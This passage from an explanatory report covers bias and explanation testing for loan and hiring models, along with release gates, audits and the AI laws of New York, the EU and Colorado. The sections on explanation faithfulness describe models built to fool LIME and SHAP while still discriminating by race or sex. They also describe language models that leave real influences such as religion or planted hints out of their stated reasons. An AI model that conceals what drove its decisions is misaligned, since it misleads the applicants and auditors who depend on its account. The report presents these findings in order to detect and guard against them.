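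The wording affects whether applicants can spot errors in the lender's data. An applicant who owes only €2,000 will spot the mistake if the notice includes the recorded debt of €12,000, but may miss it if it includes only the phrase "€10,000 less debt".

### Measuring fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. One test adds the contributions to the baseline and compares the total with the model's score. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses this formula:

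fidelity = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the model's scores)

A result of 1 means the totals match the scores exactly, but the test mainly checks the arithmetic. If the software swapped the two values and gave debt −0.10 and credit history −0.20, the total would still be −0.30 and the explanation would pass.

A removal test can catch that mistake. The lender replaces the input that supposedly matters most with baseline values and measures how far the score moves. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this for the k most important inputs and again for the k least important:

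effect of removal = average of |original score − score after replacing k inputs|

For the refused applicant, replacing the debt value raises the score from 0.20 to 0.45, while replacing the credit history value raises it only to 0.35. Debt matters more, so the correct explanation passes and the swapped one fails. The result depends on the replacement values, which should match the baseline in the requirement.

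Stability is how little an explanation changes when the inputs barely change. The energy-systems paper that supplied the first fidelity formula measures it like this:

stability = 1 − (average change in the contributions / average size of the contributions)

Both averages use the square root of the sum of squares. If adding €50 of debt changes the contributions from −0.20 and −0.10 to −0.17 and −0.13, the change is 0.042, the original size is 0.224 and the stability is 0.81. The explanation should change if the extra €50 takes the applicant past a point where the model's score drops sharply, so low stability isn't always a fault. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues allow for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the score.

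Lenders can also check whether the ranking of inputs survives retraining. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 versions of a credit-card model from different random starting points and compared their rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12D / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of inputs. To get D, the analyst adds up each input's ranks, subtracts the average total, squares the differences and sums them. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

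### Published pass marks

*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, sets its own thresholds for W. It calls a value above 0.7 suitable for regulatory documentation, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything lower a reason for caution. The paper applies these bands inconsistently, since its table labels a score of 0.509 low when it should be moderate. Another model scored a perfect 1.000, but only because the test ranked compressed internal features instead of the original inputs, and a regulator couldn't use that ranking to explain a decision.

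Kendall's W also describes a model's overall ranking, so a model could pass even if its explanations for individual applicants are inconsistent. Without an accepted metric, researchers have mostly set their own pass marks. A lender that adopts 0.7 is following a convention, much as the fairness toolkits did with 0.80.

### When explanation methods disagree

To compare two explanations of the same decision, the lender can count how many of their top k inputs match:

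feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

If SHAP lists debt, credit history and income, and another method lists credit history, debt and job tenure, the feature agreement is two-thirds. No input has the same rank in both lists, so the rank agreement is zero. The lender should also check whether both methods agree on which inputs raised the score and which lowered it.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed these measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* after interviewing 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on data including criminal records, loans, news articles and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants.

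They also showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. When one of the two came from a version of SHAP, participants chose it 67 percent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent had no principled approach, refers to the 12 people in the first two groups.

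Choosing an attribution method by intuition is particularly bad because a lender needs explanations most when a model does something unexpected. Always using SHAP is easier to defend, but *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested several methods and found that none was best in all conditions. It recommends choosing by measured fidelity instead of reputation.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match. It advises checking first that both methods explain the same output and treat missing inputs the same way. Agreement can also look stronger than it is. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. On a credit dataset,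 the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six.

Even a single explanation method can give different reasons for the same decision if the lender changes its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP on models trained on 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction, their top three inputs differed by at least one in 76.8 percent of cases. Both explanations can be correct, because the models can reach the same answer in different ways. The lender should therefore run its agreement test on one fixed model and generate new reasons whenever it replaces that model.

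### A biased model with harmless explanations

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to cheat. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided almost entirely by race or sex but were designed to mislead the explanation methods. On the COMPAS records, LIME ranked an irrelevant input first for every defendant tested, and SHAP did so for 84 percent. On German loan data, where the original model used only the applicant's sex, LIME ranked a harmless financial input first for 91 percent of applicants and SHAP for 85 percent.

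The models designed to mislead LIME still made the same decisions about real people as the openly biased ones. One group never received the favourable outcome, so the impact ratio was zero and a simple comparison of selection rates would have exposed the bias. Those models also failed to mislead SHAP, which is a good reason to use more than one method. Defences have appeared since, such as the one proposed in *SHLIME* (2025). But an auditor should still check the outcomes before accepting a clean explanation as evidence that a model is fair.

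### Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not help a loan officer. To test this, the lender should record each officer's decision before and after they see the model's advice, and compare officers who get an explanation with officers who get only the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct decision to the AI's wrong one. As a rate, this is:

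over-reliance = correct decisions changed to match wrong advice / all correct decisions that met wrong advice

If officers make this mistake in 10 of 50 such cases with only the score and in 20 of 50 with an explanation, the explanation has doubled over-reliance. The lender also needs to count how often correct advice fixed an officer's wrong first decision, because an explanation that made officers ignore the model would also reduce over-reliance.

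According to Krishna and colleagues, earlier experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied the question with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. Each participant saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of the eight Shapley versions. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, though the margins of error were wide enough that the study could have missed a modest gain. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60 percent, so a lender that saw only the confidence ratings would conclude that the explanations were working. Standard measures of fidelity and stability also did not predict which explanations people found clearer or more convincing,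 so they can't replace testing with people.

Written reasons don't necessarily protect people from bad AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and online workers received AI suggestions about tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors were also wrong 66 percent of the time and online workers 76 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Adding written reasoning or highlighted text did not remove the problem.

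Other research, such as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), has found benefits from explanations. Research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that results differ because explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose someone typed an applicant's income as €320 a month instead of €3,200. A chart showing that low income reduced the score would look reasonable, but putting the recorded income next to the applicant's payslip would let the officer spot the missing digit in seconds.

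Applicants may need a different kind of explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the GDPR, experts found SHAP charts confusing and only partly suitable for contesting a decision.

### Why a language model's stated reason may be wrong

A language model can explain its decision in sentences that are easier to follow than a confusing chart, but it produces them the same way as any other text, by generating words that are likely to follow what came before. An explanation written after a refusal can't have caused the refusal. Reasoning written before an answer can affect the answer, but may omit other influences on it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their output, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision itself.

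Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications, looking for factors that changed the models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasons. In one test, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

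A loan officer who read either explanation alone would probably have found it convincing. The effect was small. Another language model wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than religion. The researchers screened for this and discarded 42 percent of the factors they had planned to test.

A more common test plants a hint. As *CRoS* (2026) describes it, the researchers pick questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and see whether the model switches. They then calculate:

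acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence / all switched answers

Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models disclosed using a hint in well under 20 percent of cases, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, from 12 models with downloadable weights. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer in 55.4 percent of these cases, and in neither in another 11.8 percent. Anyone who read only the final answers would therefore have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. A lender should keep the reasoning as well as the answer, though in some cases the reasoning didn't mention the hint either.

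### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like these look only for failures and don't measure how much a typical explanation reveals. They asked 18 models to make predictions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide about a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

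gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

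However, for 5 to 15 percent of explanations, all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This evidence is compatible with the failures that Arcuschin and colleagues found. An explanation that correctly describes the role of debt and income can help people predict most decisions, even if it leaves out the small effect of religion. That may be enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of how the model behaves, but a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision, and an auditor needs to know about the omitted factor.

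Looking inside the model does not yet offer an easy alternative. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent three tools for reading a language model's internal activity. None of the tools helped the agent predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour any better than it could by reading the conversation alone. Training was more promising, because models that practised predicting how such changes would affect their own answers improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training.

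### Requirements that rely on a model's own account

If the lender requires only that a language model explain each decision, any plausible paragraph will meet the requirement. The lender should test whether the explanation is true. If the stated reason for a refusal is the applicant's debt, the lender can lower the debt figure, run the application again and see whether the decision changes. It should repeat each run several times, because language models can give different answers to identical applications.

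The test also needs a control, because otherwise the lender might mistake the effect of any edit for proof that the stated reason was real. Rastogi (2026) shows this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* When a model's stated reason for ruling out an option was a missing fact, Rastogi added the fact and ran the model again. In one group of three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, but in a second group it did not. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect when Rastogi added it to the option criticised in the model's explanation than to one not mentioned there.

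Testing the stated reasons won't reveal unstated ones, so the lender also has to change inputs that are missing from the model's explanation, such as religion, name or writing style, and check that the decision stays the same.

For an ordinary loan, it is simpler to let a scorecard or another testable model make the decision and use a language model only to put the reasons into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) recommends this, but the language model can still misstate the reasons. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main factors behind a credit decision, with the direction of each. In the case they audited, it described three factors that had lowered the applicant's risk as raising it. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Whatever the model's size, the lender can have software compare every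 factor and direction in the draft with the attributions, and hold back any notice that doesn't match.

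## Turning the numbers into a release decision, an audit and monitoring

The lender has to decide which test results would stop a model. A release gate is a check that a model must pass before the lender uses or updates it. The lender should write the gate down before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

### A written specification for the loan model

The figures below are invented. The limit of 0.80 is the lender's own policy.

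| Item | The lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approving or refusing a personal loan at a cut-off of 600. A new cut-off counts as a new model. |
| Main metric | Impact ratio of approval rates, counting every complete application |
| Second metric | Gap in true positive rates. More than 5 percentage points leads to an investigation. |
| Groups | Three comparisons decide the release: groups A and B, women and men, and applicants under and over 40. Combinations of these groups can lead to an investigation. |
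| Bias threshold | 0.80 |
| Sample | At least 1,000 recent applicants per group, whose records the developers did not use in training. The test report gives the number of applicants whose group is unknown. |
| Confidence rule | Pass if the whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 0.80, fail if all of it is below, and investigate otherwise. |
| Explanation tests | In at least 389 of 400 sampled refusals, the stated reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people at the cut-off. Making the stated change and rerunning the model produces an approval. |
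| Owner | The head of credit risk. A team that does not report to the developers runs the tests. |
| Action on failure | The lender does not release the model. The team looks for a less discriminatory alternative within one percentage point of the most accurate model. An investigation also blocks release and must end within 30 days. |
| Exceptions | The chief risk officer and the head of compliance can grant one together, in writing, for six months. Only the board can renew it. |
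| Monitoring | Approval rates every month and the full set of tests every quarter |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or sooner if the inputs, the supplier or the kind of customer changes |

The main metric uses approvals because the lender knows them at once but may wait years to learn who repaid. The lender also reports default rates by group but sets no limit on them, because when base rates differ between groups, a third limit would be hard to meet along with the other two.

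The pass mark is 389 matching reasons in 400 refusals, which allows for chance. A score of 380 would be exactly 95 percent, but a system that was right only 93 percent of the time could reach it by luck. With 389 matches, the lender can be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 95 percent.

The lender should apply the same tests to the model it already uses. Candidate Q, from the search for less discriminatory models, has an impact ratio of 0.70 and fails. But if the lender currently uses the first loan model, whose ratio is 0.58, blocking Q would leave group B with 350 approvals per 1,000 applicants instead of 413. That is a good reason for a temporary exception, which the lender should record.

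### How certain the lender needs to be

The second loan model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.83. Another 2,000 applicants would give a slightly different ratio. A standard formula estimates how much it could vary:

SE = √[(1 − r₁) / (n₁ × r₁) + (1 − r₂) / (n₂ × r₂)]

95% interval = ratio × e^(−1.96 × SE) to ratio × e^(1.96 × SE)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. For the second loan model, SE is 0.041 and the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.90. The model passes if the lender looks only at the estimate, but not if the lower end of the interval must be above 0.80. Under the specification, the lender investigates. The first loan model's interval, 0.53 to 0.64, is entirely below 0.80, so that model fails.

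The confidence rule determines who bears the risk of a mistake. If a model passes unless the lender can show that its ratio is below 0.80, applicants bear the risk, and a small sample helps the lender. If the lender has to show that the ratio is above 0.80, it has a reason to collect more data. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the second model would have to approve 520 people from group B, a ratio of 0.87, for the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 0.80. If its true ratio is 0.83, the lender would need about 7,850 applicants per group for an 80 percent chance of passing.

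The lender should set the size of any larger sample in advance. If it checks after every batch and stops at the first pass, a chance pass becomes more likely.

A similar calculation gives the sample needed to detect a gap between two rates:

n per group = 7.85 × [r₁ × (1 − r₁) + r₂ × (1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50 and 40 percent takes about 385 people per group. Detecting one between 5 and 4 percent, rates that might describe fraud alerts, takes about 6,700 per group.

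### Small groups and many comparisons

Suppose group B includes 50 women over 60. If the model approves 30 of them, it matches group A's rate of 60 percent and the impact ratio is 1.00, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.26, so the model would not pass for this group. If it approves only 16, the ratio is 0.53, but the upper end of the interval is still just above 0.80, so the model would not fail either. With a sample this small, the confidence rule nearly always leads to an investigation. The lender can combine several quarters of data, but reading the refused applications one by one may reveal more.

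*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't easily explain. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the second loan model, the gap in approval rates is 10 points and the interval runs from 5.7 to 14.3, so the measure is 5.7 points. If group B had only 50 applicants and the model approved 25, the gap would still be 10 points but the measure would be zero. The paper uses the same idea in training, so that a model doesn't lose accuracy by closing gaps that are only noise. This seems sensible for training but risky as a release gate, because the measure will almost always be a reassuring zero if a group is small enough.

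Testing more groups also makes a model less likely to pass overall. If a model has an 80 percent chance of passing for any one group and the results are independent, it has only about an 11 percent chance of passing for all ten groups. This is why only three comparisons in the specification decide the release.

The lender can use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when it tests the combined groups for significant gaps. It first ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight groups, it compares the smallest with 0.05 / 8, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 / 8, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and treats that result and all those ranked before it as significant. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect, particularly in small groups, so the lender should still look into a large gap that isn't significant.

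### A single limit or three bands

A single limit is easy to enforce, but it treats ratios of 0.799 and 0.801 as if they were very different. Rounding can even decide the result, because 0.796 becomes 0.80 at two decimal places. A middle band gives the lender a sensible response to an uncertain result, which is to investigate. The lender could come to treat "investigate" as "release and look into it later", so the specification blocks release and sets a deadline.

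*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses bands to test software that ranks résumés. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In their framework, language models write a neutral résumé and then versions of it that signal characteristics such as sex, age or disability but list the same qualifications. The software ranks all the versions, and the framework classifies the results as pass, investigate or fail. The table shows six of the framework's nine metrics.

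| Metric | Pass | Investigate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, using the share of the original shortlist that remains | At least 0.80 | At least 0.70 | Four-fifths rule |
| Share of suitable candidates who reach the shortlist | At least 0.80 | At least 0.70 | Four-fifths rule "by analogy" |
| How near the top suitable candidates rank (nDCG) | At least 0.80 | At least 0.75 | Four-fifths rule "by analogy" |
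| Gap in true positive rates | At most 0.10 | At most 0.15 | Policy choice |
| Share of candidates who enter or leave the shortlist | At most 0.05 | At most 0.10 | Policy choice |
| Average change in score | At most 0.02 | At most 0.05 | Policy choice |

The analogy with the four-fifths rule does not work because the rule compares two groups' selection rates, whereas the two ranking measures describe how well the software performs on one set of résumés. If 20 candidates are suitable and the shortlist has 15 places, at most 75 percent of them can be shortlisted, so even a perfect ranking would miss the 0.80 limit for every group. In the framework's worked example, one of the four results in the middle band came from the neutral résumés, which can't show bias because they are the baseline. A limit of 0.80 might be a reasonable quality target, but it needs a justification other than the four-fifths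 rule.

The impact ratio also differs from the federal rule more than the table implies. For example, the framework ranks older women only against other older women and checks whether the same individuals stay on the shortlist. If the software deducted the same number of points from every older woman, their order would not change and the ratio would be a perfect 1.00. In a real applicant pool, the same penalty would lower their rank against other applicants. Only the average change in score would reveal the penalty.

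The framework's overall risk score could then hide the problem. Each fail adds three points and each investigation adds one, and the sum is divided by the maximum possible. The worked example had 90 results, with no fails and four investigations, which gives 4 / 270, or 1.5 percent. If the average score failed for all nine altered versions and everything else passed, the risk score would be 27 / 270, or 10 percent. Yashwant and colleagues label anything below 15 percent "low risk". A lender should let a serious failure block release on its own instead of averaging it with easier tests.

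### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to publish bias figures but sets no threshold for them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An employer with a ratio of 0.30 can comply by publishing it. Lawmakers expected publicity and the risk of lawsuits to push employers towards fairer tools.

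For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

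Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. In companion interviews, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, broke the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason not to publish, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.60 could help someone win a much more expensive lawsuit.

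In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53 percent of them. Each audit contains many ratios and needs only one low result to count, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. The larger problem was the data behind the ratios. Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, and one of these generated candidates' scores at random. Others pooled several employers' data, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool performed at the company that posted the audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that the city's own example appears to combine data from different jobs, which can hide a low ratio for one of them.

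In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know some applicants' race or sex. If x applicants are missing this information, Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range for a group by assuming that all of them belong to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose the second loan model also assessed 200 people whose group the lender doesn't know. Depending on which of them belong to Group B, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent, and its impact ratio from 0.69 to 0.97. Across the audits that reported how much data was missing, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that applicants whose group was unknown resembled the others.

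The city did little to find these problems. The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with a larger budget, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities.

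Adding a limit of 0.80 would not have fixed the law by itself, because employers with low ratios would have had even more reason to decide that it didn't cover their tools. A city that wanted a limit would first need to define which tools the law covers and make employers send their audits to a regulator. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would also stop employers from overwriting old results. The lender can likewise give its auditor every test result, including failures, with the model's version number, the dates of the data and the raw counts.

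### The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent or reduce it. Under Article 9, they must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define in advance. After release, providers must collect and analyse data on its performance. Deployers, such as banks, must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act therefore requires much of what is in the lender's specification but does not set its bias limits.

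These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

The details may come from technical standards, such as prEN 18283 on managing bias, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting. If the European Commission officially recognises a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A lender shouldn't count on prEN 18283 to set a numerical limit on bias, because one figure would be hard to justify for uses as different as credit scoring, exam marking and border control.

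Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law drops companies' duty to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Colorado never set a maximum disparity, but that duty would have given companies a reason to choose one. Other discrimination laws still apply. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the replacement as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

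### How release gates fail

A team can get a model through a gate by changing the test. The first loan model fails on its impact ratio but would pass if the team switched to predictive parity. The sign of such metric shopping is a test report whose metric, groups or limit differs from the dated specification. Yashwant and colleagues warn about "threshold-shopping" and require teams to fix their limits before computing results. But they also allow a second, more lenient set of limits for executives, which might accept a score change of 0.04 instead of 0.02. They show both sets together, but an executive who looks only at the colours may well remember the set with more green results.

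A biased model can also pass through repeated testing. If a model's true impact ratio is 0.76 and each group has 1,000 applicants, it has about a 12 percent chance of scoring 0.80 or more. If a team tests ten equally biased versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 71 percent. Requiring the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.80 reduces the chance for a single version to roughly one in a thousand. The lender should still use its final set of test applicants only once. Signs of tuning to the test set include a long list of attempts, scores just above the limit and a lower ratio on new applicants.

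A model that passes its fairness tests without manipulation can become unfair later because its applicants or the economy change. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose a cut-off that keeps the gap between groups within a limit, which a regulator might set. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to choose the cut-off, and it weakens as a group's sample shrinks. The lender therefore has to keep checking for drift, and a change in approval rates or applicants' incomes with no change to the model is a sign of it.

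Monthly figures are too noisy to rely on alone. If the lender receives 100 applications a month from each group, the second loan model's monthly ratio could easily range from 0.65 to 1.07 without any real change. To detect a fall in group B's approval rate from 50 to 40 percent, the lender needs about 385 applicants from before the change and 385 from after it, and each set takes about four months to collect. The lender should use the monthly figures to catch sudden problems, such as those caused by a faulty software update, and the quarterly tests to look for slower changes. A gap in true positive rates takes longer to detect because the lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay.

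Exceptions are harder to judge because each one may be reasonable. The lender had a good argument for releasing Candidate Q with a ratio of 0.70. If it renews that exception twice and then releases another model at 0.68 because Q was acceptable, 0.80 is no longer its real limit. The signs of this are renewals with the same wording, expiry dates that pass without action and a record with no refused requests. The board should see how many models in use depend on an exception, and the lowest ratio among those models. If most models in use do, the board should either enforce 0.80 or openly adopt a lower limit and defend it.
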